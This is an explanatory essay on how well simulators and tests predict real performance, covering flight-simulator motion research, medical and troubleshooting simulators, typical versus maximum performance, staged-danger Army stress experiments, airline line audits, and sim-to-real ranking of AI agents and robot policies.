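Six results in the same direction are more persuasive than one, even with small groups. In the experiment that covered the whole course, students averaged almost 60 hours in the simulator, so motion had plenty of time to make a difference. Students who trained with motion needed about 1% more hours in the airplane than those who trained without it, but each group had only four students.

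In the air combat experiment, motion improved pilots' scores in the simulator but not their flying in the real fighter, which suggests that simulator scores can mislead when used as a test. On a nine-point scale, the average rating of pilots who trained with motion rose from 3.93 to 5.45 in the simulator, while the rating of those who trained without it rose from 3.94 to 4.85. In the fighter, the motion group averaged 4.13 and the no-motion group 4.20, while pilots who had never used the simulator averaged 4.44. Martin suspected that some of the improvement in the simulator ratings arose because the instructors expected their pupils to learn.

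In the bombing experiment, pilots practised in a simulator of the T-37 and then dropped bombs from a different airplane, the F-5B. In the shallowest dives, bombs dropped by pilots who had trained with motion missed by an average of 148 feet, compared with 138 feet for those trained without motion and 200 feet for the control group. The practice had clearly helped, even though the simulator represented a different airplane. However, the instructors' ratings of how the pilots flew the bombing pattern showed no reliable difference between the trained pilots and the control group.

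In a 1976 experiment at the University of Illinois, Jacobs trained 27 people in three groups in a simple simulator. The cabin stayed still for one group, banked realistically for another, and banked the wrong way at random about half the time for the third. AVweb's *Simulator Training*, a magazine article on simulator motion, reports that none of the participants noticed anything unusual, even when the experimenters asked them. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues report that the group with realistic motion made the fewest errors in the simulator, but that all three groups then did equally well in a real airplane. They note that the simulator was primitive by later standards and that the tasks were gentle, such as climbs and turns, in which pilots may not need motion cues.

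### Motion that pilots cause and motion that warns them

The choice of tasks may have mattered more than the quality of the equipment. In 1976 Gundry distinguished two kinds of motion. Manoeuvre motion results from the pilot's own actions, as when the pilot turns the wheel and the airplane tilts. Disturbance motion results from events outside the pilot's control, as when a gust lifts a wing or an engine fails and the nose swings to one side. The psychologist Paul Caro applied this distinction to training in 1979, arguing that researchers studying motion had not connected the kind of motion they simulated with what pilots were supposed to learn.

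Pilots expect manoeuvre motion, so feeling it gives them little new information unless the aircraft is unstable and needs constant correction. Disturbance motion can alert them to a problem before they see it on the instruments. This may explain why the Air Force experiments found no benefit, since most of their tasks involved only manoeuvre motion.

Experiments inside simulators support the distinction. Hosman and van der Vaart had three airline pilots counteract random disturbances or follow a moving target. Motion improved their performance at both tasks, but more so with the disturbances.

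It is unclear whether disturbance motion improves training. In 1978 Ryan, Scott and Browning trained young naval pilots on manoeuvres that included engine failures and then tested them in real airplanes. In the simulator, motion improved performance on only one manoeuvre, a take-off with an engine failure, as Caro would have predicted. The pilots who had trained with motion did not keep this advantage in the real airplanes. However, only ten of the 49 pilots had trained with motion, and those ten did not all fly the same type of airplane in the test.

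The FAA and the Volpe Center, a government transport research institute, ran a more careful series of three experiments on airline pilots. All used quasi-transfer and focused on tasks in which motion should matter, especially handling an engine failure during take-off.

*Simulator Fidelity* (Bürki-Cohen, Boothe and colleagues, 2000) tested 42 regional airline crews without telling them or their instructors whether the simulator's motion was on. Training with motion did not lead to better grades in the final test. Crews who had trained with it controlled their speed better after an engine failure, but their pitch was less steady. A serious flaw in the experiment was that the simulator, though officially approved, barely reproduced the sideways push that follows an engine failure, which may be the cue pilots need most.

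For the next experiment, the researchers therefore adjusted the motion of a Boeing 747 simulator to reproduce that push better. Bürki-Cohen and Go report in *The Effect of Simulator Motion Cues on Initial Training of Airline Pilots* that pilots with motion reacted to the engine failure up to half a second sooner than pilots without it. The difference vanished when both groups then flew with motion. On a landing approach with one engine failed and shifting winds, the pilots who had trained without motion stayed closer to the correct path than those who had trained with it.

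All these pilots already knew how the real airplane moved, so Bürki-Cohen and Go repeated the experiment with 49 new recruits who had never flown the airplane or its simulator. Equipment problems left complete data for only 29. During training, recruits whose simulator moved responded to the engine failure 0.47 seconds faster on average, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. Once the others got motion too, they immediately reacted just as quickly. The recruits who had trained with motion moved the control column more steadily after the failure and held their speed slightly better, by about 1.3 knots on average. These small advantages lasted into the final test.

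The reaction times suggest why a useful cue may have little training value. Pilots can respond to a sudden sideways lurch the first time they feel it, without having to learn that it means trouble, so leaving it out of training does not slow their reactions later.

For the NASA experiment reported in *Transfer of Training on the Vertical Motion Simulator*, Zaal, Schroeder and Chung used the world's largest flight simulator, which can move about ten times as far as an ordinary one. They trained 61 private and commercial pilots, none of whom had flown an airliner, each with one of four amounts of motion, and then tested them all with the largest amount.

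In recovering from a stall at high altitude, pilots who had trained with no motion or a little typically set off the stall warning again during the test. Those who had trained with more motion typically did not. After an engine failure, however, more motion in training went with slower reactions:

| Motion during training | Average reaction time in the test |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.58 seconds |
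| Small platform | 1.69 seconds |
| Large platform | 1.71 seconds |
| Full range of the NASA simulator | 2.05 seconds |

This is the opposite of what one would expect if pilots had to practise with disturbance motion to benefit from it. The researchers suggest that pilots who trained without motion learned to make better use of what they could see, and kept that skill when motion became available. The stall result can be reconciled with the theory, which predicts that manoeuvre motion helps only when an airplane is less stable than usual, as it is close to a stall. Five of the 17 comparisons showed significant differences. Chance alone would produce about one, so some of the effects are probably real, but relying on any single one would be risky.

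In 2012 de Winter, Dodou and Mulder combined decades of such experiments in a meta-analysis. As AVweb reports, they found no evidence that simulator motion improves performance in real aircraft. The case for motion must therefore rest on quasi-transfer tests, which did show a benefit. Motion seemed important for beginners learning to deal with disturbances or to control unstable vehicles, and it helped more with helicopters than with airplanes. Experienced pilots practising ordinary manoeuvres in airplanes gained little.

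Gundry and Caro's distinction therefore explains fairly well when motion helps people fly a simulator. It explains less well when they need motion to learn, because it doesn't account for whether they have to learn to use the cue.

Training with badly timed motion can be worse than training with none. In a 1981 experiment by Levison, people learned to hold a simulated aircraft level in gusts while the cabin moved later than the picture. A delay of 80 milliseconds did no harm. People who trained with a delay of 300 milliseconds did worse, when later tested with properly timed motion, than people who had trained without motion. The cabin moved just as far at both delays, so this is a failure of functional fidelity.

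### What regulators require

American airline pilots can complete all their training and checks for a new type of airplane in an approved simulator, then first fly the real one, under supervision, with passengers on board. The simulator score is then the regulator's last evidence that a pilot is ready, which makes the FAA cautious. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues explained in 1998 that the FAA would keep requiring simulator motion as long as there was any reasonable sign that it helped, because simulators with motion had a good record over twenty years. They also gave the opposing view, that a good record with motion does not show that motion was responsible, and that the requirement might keep small airlines from using simulators at all.

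The FAA still requires full flight simulators to move. Those at levels A and B need at least three of the six kinds of movement, and those at levels C and D need all six. Simpler flight training devices don't need to move, but pilots can do fewer of their required tasks in them. According to Zaal, Schroeder and Chung, about 80 percent of the roughly 800 devices the FAA had approved by the time of their study had all six kinds of movement. They attribute this partly to pilots' preference for motion and partly to caution, because there are so many possible combinations of cues that regulators find it safest to ask for as much realism as possible.

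Deciding how good the motion must be has proved harder. In 2002 the FAA proposed minimum figures for how far and how fast the platform should move. The airlines asked what training deficiencies the existing simulators had caused, and the committee the FAA set up to consider the objections left the figures out of its recommendations.

The European aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed in 2020 to replace the single level with a separate grade for each feature, including the cockpit layout, flight model, sound, outside view and motion. Each feature would be graded as absent, generic, representative of a class of aircraft, or specific to one type. Regulators could then match the grades to the task. A device for practising radio navigation, for example, needs accurate instruments but perhaps no motion. The idea comes from a manual by the International Civil Aviation Organization. The manual also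 distinguishes introducing a pilot to a task from training the pilot to full proficiency, since a device may be good enough only for the introduction.

Grading each feature avoids Miller's problem of treating fidelity as a single quantity. But it requires evidence about each one, and researchers have studied few features as thoroughly as motion.

### Costly and cheap simulators in medicine

Medical schools can pay nearly six figures for a simulator. In *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning*, Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012) point out that most studies compare people trained on such machines with people who had no training, a comparison that cannot justify the price. They found 24 studies that compared expensive, realistic simulators with cheap, simple ones. These studies covered listening to the heart and lungs, surgical techniques, and complex tasks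 such as resuscitating a patient.

Both kinds of simulator clearly improved performance. Nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the more realistic, expensive kind, and the average differences were only 1 to 2 percent. Any one study might have been too small to detect a difference, but a large advantage should have shown up in the averages.

The finding is less surprising given what the cheap simulators left out. A trainee has to listen just as carefully to a recorded heart murmur whether it comes from a laptop or from the chest of a lifelike manikin. The manikin has more physical fidelity, but for this skill the two may have the same psychological fidelity. The results are therefore evidence against paying for realistic appearance, but they would not justify removing features that a skill depends on, such as the resistance of tissue to a needle.

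Taylor and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in performance in the airplane between pilots who had practised instrument flying on a desktop computer and those who had used a certified training device.

### Practising the movements or the thinking

*Physical fidelity versus cognitive fidelity training in procedural skills acquisition* (2011) directly compared the two kinds of fidelity by randomly assigning people to four groups before they assembled a LEGO model. One group practised with the real bricks, one had no training, and two used virtual trainers. One virtual trainer was designed to reproduce the physical side of the task, and the other to reproduce the thinking it required.

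Practice with real bricks, the physical trainer or the cognitive trainer made people faster than no training did. The cognitive trainer group was slower than the group that used real bricks, but the physical trainer group was not significantly slower. Compared with no training, real bricks and the cognitive trainer significantly reduced the time people spent correcting mistakes, but the physical trainer did not.

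One plausible explanation is that copying the physical task teaches people to carry out a routine, whereas practising the thinking helps them understand it well enough to recover when it goes wrong. The results are only suggestive, because one trainer's effect can be significant and the other's not without any reliable difference between the two. Still, they show how much the choice of criterion matters, since the physical trainer could look better on total assembly time and the other on mistakes. For an aircraft engine mechanic, recovering from a mistake is probably more important than saving a few minutes.

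### Finding faults in machines

Technicians who troubleshoot electronic and mechanical systems need mostly thinking skills, and the simulators that train them range from abstract diagrams to augmented reality. *The Effect of Simulation Fidelity on Transfer of Training for Troubleshooting Professionals* (Doozandeh and Hedayati, 2022) covers 25 reports on such training, with 57 experiments and 1,481 people. Because the researchers in those reports measured success in many ways, Doozandeh and Hedayati rated both the realism of each simulator and the amount of transfer as low, medium or high.

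They conclude that simulators of medium fidelity produced the most transfer overall, especially among beginners. Their own data contradict this:

| Realism of the simulator | Experiments | Low transfer | Medium transfer | High transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Medium | 27 | 2 | 12 | 13 |
| High | 22 | 1 | 4 | 17 |

Transfer was high in 77 percent of the experiments with high-realism simulators, compared with 48 percent at medium realism and 25 percent at low realism. Among experiments with beginners, 10 of 14 with high realism produced high transfer, compared with 7 of 14 with medium realism. Medium-realism simulators lead only in the raw number of experiments with at least medium transfer (25 compared with 21), and more experiments used them.

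Doozandeh and Hedayati also report that realism helped only trainees who were already highly skilled. This would fit Alessi's curves, in which experts keep benefiting from added realism after novices stop. But the finding rests on eight experiments from three reports, five of them from a single report. All three experiments with high realism produced high transfer, and the other five produced medium transfer. Among less skilled trainees, the relationship was too weak to be significant, but it may still exist. The data therefore do not establish that skilled trainees benefit more from realism than beginners do.

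Ten of the reports gave enough figures to calculate the size of the effect. Highly realistic simulators outperformed those of medium realism by an average of 1.51 standard deviations, a very large difference. But the results looked as if studies with less favorable findings were missing, and adjusting for this cut the advantage to 0.39, with a confidence interval from −0.57 to 1.34. So it is uncertain whether the most realistic simulators are worth paying for, though the case against very abstract ones is stronger.

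"Low fidelity" means different things in the two reviews, which helps explain why this result seems to conflict with the medical findings. In the troubleshooting review, it includes networks of abstract symbols that don't represent any actual machine. A technician who trains on these practises the logic of finding faults but doesn't learn how a particular radar or diesel engine works, and that knowledge is part of the skill.

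### From training results to test scores

A cue that people can do without in training may still be necessary in a test. The airline recruits who trained without motion took about half a second longer than the others to react to an engine failure while the simulator was motionless, but reacted just as fast once it moved. An examiner who tested them in the motionless simulator would have recorded slower reactions than the same pilots showed with motion. With a strict time limit, some would have failed because the simulator lacked a cue that the real airplane provides.

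Removing motion could also change the ranking of the pilots if it slows some more than others, but these experiments did not report how much the delay varied between pilots. Suppose that pilots' reaction times with motion have a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. If removing the motion slows every pilot by exactly 0.47 seconds, the ranking stays the same and the correlation between the two sets of times is 1. If the delay averages 0.47 seconds but varies between pilots with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, independently of their reaction times with motion, the correlation drops to about 0.71. The group averages are identical in the two cases, and a training experiment normally compares only the averages.

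Examiners may also judge different things in different simulators without noticing. The first FAA/Volpe experiment tested pilots before any practice, and their grades for handling an engine failure were about the same with and without motion. Bürki-Cohen, Boothe and colleagues then checked which recorded measurements best predicted the grades. Control of speed and pitch seemed to count mainly when the motion was on. If that is right, two pilots could get the same grade for different skills, and comparing average grades would not reveal it.

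Researchers could use training experiments to test how well simulator scores predict later scores in the airplane. This would take little extra work, because they already have both scores for each trainee and could correlate them within each group, as Koonce did with qualified pilots. They would need larger groups, however. With eight students, as in the T-37 experiment, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.9.

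Zaal, Schroeder and Chung noticed a problem that a more realistic platform would not solve. Their landing task included an upward gust at a fixed point on the approach. After a few practice runs, some pilots began to fly low just before that point so that the gust would carry them back to the correct path, which meant that in the test they were anticipating the gust instead of reacting to it.

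## How people perform when they do not know they are being tested

The pilots who flew low to meet the gust had learned from practice where it would come. But even people who have never seen a scenario would know, even in a perfect copy of an airliner, that they were being tested, and this can change how they behave. Suppose one captain reads out every item of the landing checklist on every flight, while another skips half of them unless an examiner is watching. Both read out every item in the simulator, so they get the same mark. Neither is afraid of dying there, and both may concentrate harder for a two-hour test than they could through a month of night flights.

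Being tested distorts the ranking of people only if it changes some people's performance more than others'. To find out how much this effect varies between people, researchers have to measure their performance both in a test and during ordinary work.

### Maximum and typical performance

In 1988 Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli compared two measures of speed for nearly 1,400 supermarket cashiers. In the test, the cashiers rang up a standard cart of groceries as quickly and accurately as they could while someone timed them. The stores' electronic tills also recorded their speed on ordinary shifts. Test speed and everyday speed correlated at only 0.14 among new employees and 0.32 among experienced ones. Both measures were fairly reliable, so measurement error explains little of the weakness of these correlations.

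The researchers called the test result maximum performance and the till record typical performance. People show their maximum performance when they know that someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to sustain the effort only briefly. Typical performance is what they do over a long period when nobody is specifically evaluating them. Lee Cronbach had used the same two terms for kinds of selection test, and Klehe and Latham (2013), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, brought the two uses together. Tests of knowledge and skill measure what people can do, which is only part of what determines how they work day to day.

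A simple model gives an idea of what the cashiers' correlations imply. Suppose that everyday speed equals maximum speed minus a shortfall, that the two are unrelated, and that both speeds are measured without error. If the standard deviation of the shortfall is *k* times that of maximum speed, then

correlation = 1 ÷ √(1 + *k*²)

A correlation of 0.32 requires a *k* of about 3. Experienced cashiers would then differ three times as much in how far they fall short of their maximum speed as in the maximum speed itself. A more realistic test of maximum speed could not change that.

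Lack of effort does not explain all of the shortfall. A cashier on a busy lane has a queue to work through, while one on a quiet lane waits for shoppers to find their wallets. The standard cart removed these differences along with differences in motivation. The cashiers may also be an extreme case, since a 2012 meta-analysis by Jeremy Beus and Daniel Whitman found an average correlation of 0.42 between typical and maximum performance after correcting for unreliability.

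Maximum performance is sometimes a better criterion than typical performance. A pilot whose engine fails on take-off will try as hard as possible, so a test of maximum performance seems well suited to predicting how the pilot will respond. An airline worried about skipped checklists needs to know about typical performance, which the same test may barely predict.

### Doctors and unannounced patients

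Medical researchers similarly distinguish competence, what a doctor can do, from performance, what the doctor does from day to day. *Competence and performance* (1990), a review of 18 studies, proposed keeping the two separate when judging the quality of care. To measure both in the same way, researchers can send actors posing as ordinary patients to a doctor's surgery. Rethans and van Boven (1987), in *Simulated patients in general practice*, did this with 48 Dutch general practitioners, using actors who were indistinguishable from real patients.

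*Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?* (Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues, 1991) compared how doctors performed when actors visited them posing as patients with how they performed in an exam. The doctors had agreed to receive actors within the next three years, but they did not know when the visits would come or what complaints the actors would have. At least a year later, actors came with four cases: a tension headache, acute diarrhoea, shoulder pain and a diabetes check-up. The doctors detected none of the actors. Five months after the visits, 34 of the doctors went to the medical school and saw the same four cases, played by different actors, in rooms fitted out like their own. The researchers asked them to do their best and told them that there was no time pressure.

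After each consultation, the actor recorded what the doctor had done, using a checklist based on national standards. The checklist classed actions as obligatory, intermediate or superfluous.

| Average for the four cases together | In the surgery | In the exam | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obligatory actions, out of 68 | 37.1 | 49.1 | 0.00 |
| All actions | 54.7 | 81.8 | −0.04 |
| Minutes spent | 38.7 | 55.6 | 0.49 |

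The doctors took about 50 percent more actions in the exam than at work, and their totals in the two settings were almost uncorrelated (−0.04). With 34 doctors, the 95 percent confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.37 to 0.30, which is consistent with a modest relationship but not a strong one. Rethans and colleagues acknowledge that four cases are few.

Much of the difference in the averages may come from the doctors spending longer with patients in the exam. They worked at almost the same rate in both settings, taking 1.4 actions a minute in the surgery and 1.5 in the exam. Obligatory actions rose by a third in the exam, while superfluous ones more than doubled, from 9.1 to 20.3. When the researchers asked why the diabetes case had gone differently from the others, the doctors said they would normally spread the questions for a chronic disease over several appointments.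 A doctor who omitted them on the first visit may therefore have been giving good care.

Rethans and colleagues concluded that an exam can predict performance if the scoring takes efficiency and time into account. They divided the share of a doctor's actions that were obligatory by the length of the consultations, and this combined score correlated at 0.45 between the exam and actual practice. But consultation length alone correlated at 0.49, while the share of obligatory actions alone had almost no correlation. Length also varied far more between doctors, with a standard deviation in the exam of 29 percent of its average, compared with 7 percent for the share of obligatory actions. The combined score is therefore mostly a measure of speed, and there is little sign that the exam predicted which doctors would do the right things at work.

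The comparison holds the cases, the checklist and the type of patient constant, which is rare. It does not separate the effect of knowing about the test from the effects of having more time and of taking the exam second, as every doctor did. As a remedy, the researchers suggested repeating the exam under time pressure. Rethans later helped develop the Cambridge Model, in which a doctor's performance depends on competence, personal influences such as health, and the system, including the time available in the practice. On that view, an exam without the time pressure of a busy practice leaves out part of the task.

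Later studies have mostly compared unannounced actors with written cases. John Peabody and colleagues reported in 2000 that 20 doctors at two American clinics met 76 percent of the quality criteria with actors and 71 percent on the same cases on paper. The doctors did slightly better when they did not know about the test, but the paper cases also required them to write out everything they would have done. In rural India, Manoj Mohanan and colleagues found the opposite in 2015. Health workers were much less likely to give oral rehydration salts to an actor who described a child with diarrhoea than to recommend them in an interview. Both studies changed the form of the test as well as what people believed about it, so the 1991 experiment remains the cleaner comparison, although it was small.

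### Soldiers who believed the danger was real

An emergency at work calls for maximum effort but also causes fear, which a doctor's exam does not reproduce. In the 1950s, psychologists at the Human Resources Research Office, which did research for the US Army, studied why some trained soldiers fail in battle. *Human Psychophysiological Response to Stress* (Berkun, Bialek and Berry, 1959) describes how they first tried to reproduce combat physically. Soldiers crossed rope bridges 60 feet above the ground while explosions went off and live rounds passed over their heads. Every visiting observer found it realistic, but most of the soldiers said they had enjoyed it, and the tests showed little effect of stress on their performance.

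The team then tried three days and nights of harassment with little sleep and cold rations. Soldiers in the control group, who had spent the time playing cards and relaxing, tended to be more upset than the harassed soldiers. The researchers concluded that soldiers did not believe the Army would expose them to real harm outside combat. They also realised that they could not tell whether a man who stayed calm in the mock battle was brave or just knew that a real battle was unlikely in California in peacetime.

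The researchers therefore stopped copying the sights and sounds of battle and staged accidents instead. In one experiment, a soldier was alone at a radio post in a canyon, reporting aircraft, when he heard that artillery shells were going astray. Explosions began nearby and his transmitter seemed to fail. Headquarters had lost his position, and he had to repair the radio so that a helicopter could find him. Soldiers in two control groups had to repair the same radio for ordinary reasons, such as getting food and water, and heard similar speeches so that they would be equally distracted. Ten of the 29 men under apparent shellfire ran away, while none of the 40 controls did. Kubala and Warnick (1979), in *A Review of Selected Literature on Stresses Affecting Soldiers in Combat*, report that eight fled, but chance could not plausibly explain either figure.

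The men who stayed repaired the radio about as fast on average as the controls. Their times varied more, though, and the comparison excludes the men who ran, whom fear had affected most. A test that recorded only the average repair time of those who finished would have missed the main result.

Another experiment had three groups repair a telephone for different reasons. In the first group, each trainee sat in a bunker, connected some wires and threw a switch, and an explosion followed in the canyon below. A voice on the intercom told him that a man was badly hurt and asked whether he had done the wiring right. He then had to repair the telephone to call an ambulance. The second group had to repair it to order rations, and the third was told that the repair was a test. The men who thought it was a test were the fastest on all three repair measures, and the 28 who thought that a life depended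 on them were the slowest. Only seven of the 28 realised that it was an experiment, even when a psychologist came in at the end with a form listing words for feelings.

The test group and the emergency group differed by a statistically significant amount on all three measures. The researchers report no significant difference between the test group and the men ordering rations, so the experiment does not establish that knowing about a test improves performance by itself. The emergency group experienced fear, guilt and the distraction of urgent messages at the same time. In interviews, these men described reading the instructions repeatedly while thinking about the injured soldier. One could not remove a panel because he never thought of using the screwdriver on the shelf beside him.

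Berkun (1964), in *Performance Decrement under Psychological Stress*, found that experienced soldiers did better than trainees when they believed the danger was real, but worse when there was no threat. An ordinary test on the telephone would have ranked the trainees higher, which is the wrong order for an emergency. Because each man took part under only one condition, the results cannot show how well an individual's calm performance would have predicted his performance when he believed he was in danger.

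*Experimental studies of psychological stress in man* (Berkun, Bialek and colleagues, 1962), a longer account of the programme, argues that people must accept a simulated threat as genuine before research can show what makes them effective under stress. This requires psychological fidelity in its emotional sense, and the rope bridges show that expensive physical fidelity may not provide it. For training, however, *A Conceptual Model of Behavior Under Stress, With Implications for Combat Training* (Kern, 1966) recommends realistic cues for the skills a soldier must use but less realistic signs of danger, because repeated exposure to convincing threats could teach soldiers to expect harm. This was a theory rather than a test result, but it gives a reason why the best training simulator for a dangerous job might be a poor test for it.

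The ethical objections are serious. The soldiers had not volunteered, and the researchers made some of them believe they were about to die or had maimed a comrade. The researchers argued that surprise was essential and that volunteers would have been unrepresentative. They kept medical staff nearby, had psychologists explain the deception immediately afterwards, and interviewed the men again a week or two later. They reported no lasting ill effects, but men in their first weeks in the Army may not have felt free to complain to the people running the experiment.

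Kubala and Warnick wrote that by 1979 the rules on informed consent had made staged accidents unacceptable. They also noted that consent would ruin the method, because a soldier who has read a description of a fake artillery accident is unlikely to fear it. People who agree to a frightening experiment probably tolerate stress better than most, so studies of volunteers will tend to underestimate the effects of stress.

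### Check flights and routine flights

Airlines can try to make observation harmless, although they cannot test crews secretly by using actors as passengers. In 1994 managers at Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether pilots used what a new course had taught them about cockpit teamwork. Their evidence came from simulator training and from line checks, in which an examiner grades a crew on an ordinary flight. According to *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003), many managers thought that these were good at finding gaps in proficiency but did not reflect how crews really worked together. Researchers from the University of Texas helped the airline put observers in the spare cockpit seat on more than 450 scheduled flights.

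The method became known as the line operations safety audit (LOSA). Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* reports more than 20,000 observations at over 70 airlines. Its developers exclude check flights because pilots might "fake good performance", and LOSA Collaborative's *What makes LOSA different from other observational methods?* calls this "angel performance". Observers therefore record no names, dates or flight numbers. Crews can refuse to take part, most observers are fellow pilots, and the airline and the pilots' association sign an agreement that nobody will use the findings for discipline. Across more than 2,200 observed flights, Klinect and colleagues knew of no airline that had disciplined a pilot because of an audit.

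An audit can reveal procedures that crews often break on purpose, though they would presumably follow them in front of an examiner. Audits can also track change over time: Continental Airlines counted 70 percent fewer approaches outside its limits for a stable descent in 2000 than in 1996, after it had trained its pilots in managing errors. But Klinect and colleagues give no figures for the same crews on check flights and routine flights, so the claim that pilots perform better on checks rests on experience and common sense. A bad flight has no consequences for pilots in an audit, but they know a colleague is observing them, and some crews may still fly more carefully than usual.

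The promise of anonymity makes natural behaviour likely, but it also prevents anyone from matching a pilot's audit to that pilot's simulator score. An airline can learn that its crews as a group skip a checklist item more often than its examiners see, but not whether simulator scores rank individual pilots correctly.

Flight recorders might avoid this problem. Airlines already analyse recorded data from routine flights, mainly to find those that exceeded set limits, according to the FAA. With the pilots' agreement, an airline could give each pilot a code that only the pilots' association could decipher, and correlate how precisely they fly in the simulator with how precisely they fly on hundreds of ordinary flights. The recordings would miss much of what an observer notices, such as a checklist that nobody read aloud, but they would measure pilots' everyday performance roughly as the tills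 measured cashiers'.

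## Experiments that run the same AI system in simulation and in reality

An airline would need months of flights and its pilots' consent to compare their simulator scores with their everyday flying, and the pilots would keep learning in the meantime. AI systems are easier to study because researchers can run identical copies of one system in a simulator and in the real task, as often as their budget allows, and neither copy learns from the other's test. The hard part is deciding which features of reality the simulator has to reproduce.

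### Four ways a test environment can differ from reality

An agent observes something and acts on it, the world changes in response, and someone or something scores the result. A simulator can get any of these four wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, take this scheme from robotics and apply it to software agents. It maps onto the kinds of fidelity as follows, with invented examples:

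| Part of the environment | Robot example | Software agent example | Kind of fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent observes | The simulated camera never blurs | Test customers never make typing errors | Physical |
| What it can do | The simulated arm moves exactly as commanded | The test offers five distinct tools, while the company has fifty, some nearly identical | Functional |
| How the world responds | Simulated cups never slip | Every request succeeds, while real ones sometimes time out | Functional |
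| How success is scored | A grasp counts even if it would crush the object | The score ignores cost and delay | Outside fidelity |

Psychological fidelity has no row in the table because it depends on the first three together. A test requires the same judgement as the real work only if it leaves the same things unclear and allows the same mistakes. Scoring is a separate matter, because even a perfect copy of a company's systems makes a bad test if the examiner counts the wrong things, as happened with the medical checklists that penalised experienced doctors.

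A mismatch between what an agent observes in testing and in use can alone change which agent looks best. In tests reported by Liu and colleagues, models had to call software tools on a user's behalf. With English instructions, GPT-5 made errors in 13.5 percent of cases and Qwen3-Next-80B in 5.5 percent. With Chinese instructions, the rates were 28.5 and 46.5 percent, so a company that tested only in English would have chosen the worse model for its Chinese-speaking customers. The models usually interpreted the request correctly and picked the right tool, but they filled in its fields in Chinese when the software required English.

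Liu and colleagues want developers to look for such weaknesses by adding typing errors, decoy tools and temporary failures to their tests. This would reveal what an agent is sensitive to. Predicting its success rate at work would also require knowing how often each problem occurs there.

### Measuring whether a simulator ranks systems correctly

Robotics researchers usually compare simulated and real results with three statistics. Pearson correlation is the ordinary correlation used in the earlier sections. Spearman correlation, written ρ, is the same calculation applied to ranks. With *n* systems and no ties, it is

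ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a system's rank in the simulator and its rank in reality. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

Spearman correlation treats all swaps of neighbouring ranks alike, even though confusing two nearly equal robots does little harm and confusing a good one with a bad one does a lot. The builders of a robot simulator called SIMPLER therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each pair of systems *i* and *j*, with real success rates *R*, the violation *v* is the real gap |*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*| if the simulator puts the two in the wrong order, and zero if it puts them in the right order. Then

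MMRV = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ*ᵢ* max*ⱼ* *v*(*i*, *j*)

In words, take the worst violation involving each of the *N* systems and average these. Zero is a perfect score. In this invented example, both simulators swap one pair of neighbours:

| Robot | Real success | Simulator A | Simulator B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 60% | 55% | 60% |
| Q | 55% | 60% | 20% |
| R | 20% | 20% | 55% |
| Spearman correlation | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
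| MMRV | | 0.03 | 0.23 |

A buyer who relied on simulator A would lose at most five percentage points in success rate, while one who relied on B could choose R over Q and lose 35. But a low MMRV is impressive only if the systems' real success rates differ substantially. If every robot succeeds between 50 and 53 percent of the time in reality, the MMRV cannot exceed 0.03, even if the simulator ranks them in reverse order.

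### Five robot policies in three simulators

Most simulators of robot arms come with evidence of fidelity from their own builders. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) instead compares three existing simulators on the same robots and tasks. It tests five policies, which are trained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Three are from the π family (π0, π0-FAST and π0.5) and two from the GR00T family (N1.6 and N1.7).

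Each policy attempted nine tabletop tasks, such as putting a banana in a box, both on a real arm and in simulation. The researchers then made the tasks harder in four ways. They changed the lighting or blurred the image (vision), moved things around (layout), reworded the instruction (language), or substituted objects the policy had not seen (which they call behaviour). They ran each combination of policy, task and change 20 times in simulation and 5 times on the real arm. The whole study took 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones.

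The letters A to E stand for the five policies in the order above. With changed visuals in the simulator VLA-Arena, the policies ranked C, B, A, E, D from best to worst. On the real arm, they ranked E, C, A, D, B.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank in the simulator | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Rank in reality | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

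The squared differences add up to 20, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − (6 × 20) ÷ (5 × 24), which is 0. The simulator ranked the real winner fourth and the real loser second. When the researchers reworded the instructions instead, the same simulator got all five places right. Its relative validity therefore depended on which part of the task they changed.

The averages over all the kinds of change were:

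| Simulator | Spearman | Pearson | MMRV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after fine-tuning the policies | 0.875 | 0.878 | 0.015 |

SIMPLER had no test with unseen objects, so its average covers only three kinds of change. On those three, VLA-Arena averages 0.60 and REALM still averages 0.70, so the simulators rank in the same order.

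These differences are too uncertain to justify three decimal places. Five policies can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those rankings have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.7 with the real one, so a random ranking would do as well as REALM's average on any one comparison about 12 percent of the time. The real results are noisy too. A policy that succeeds half the time will succeed at most once in five runs about 19 percent of the time. Averaging over nine tasks gives 45 real runs per policy for each kind of change, but the margin of error is still up to about 15 percentage points, so some of the rankings from real runs are probably wrong.

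A second set of real runs would have shown how well one set of real results predicts another, as Koonce's repeated airplane flights did. A rough substitute is to compare the published real rankings under different kinds of change, which have an average Spearman correlation of 0.65 with one another. REALM's 0.70 means that it predicted the real rankings about as well as a real test under somewhat different conditions would. But REALM also ranked the policies in nearly the same order every time, and a fixed order of C, E, B, A, D would have averaged 0.65. There is therefore little evidence that REALM can show which policy copes best with which kind of change.

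### Practice in the simulator

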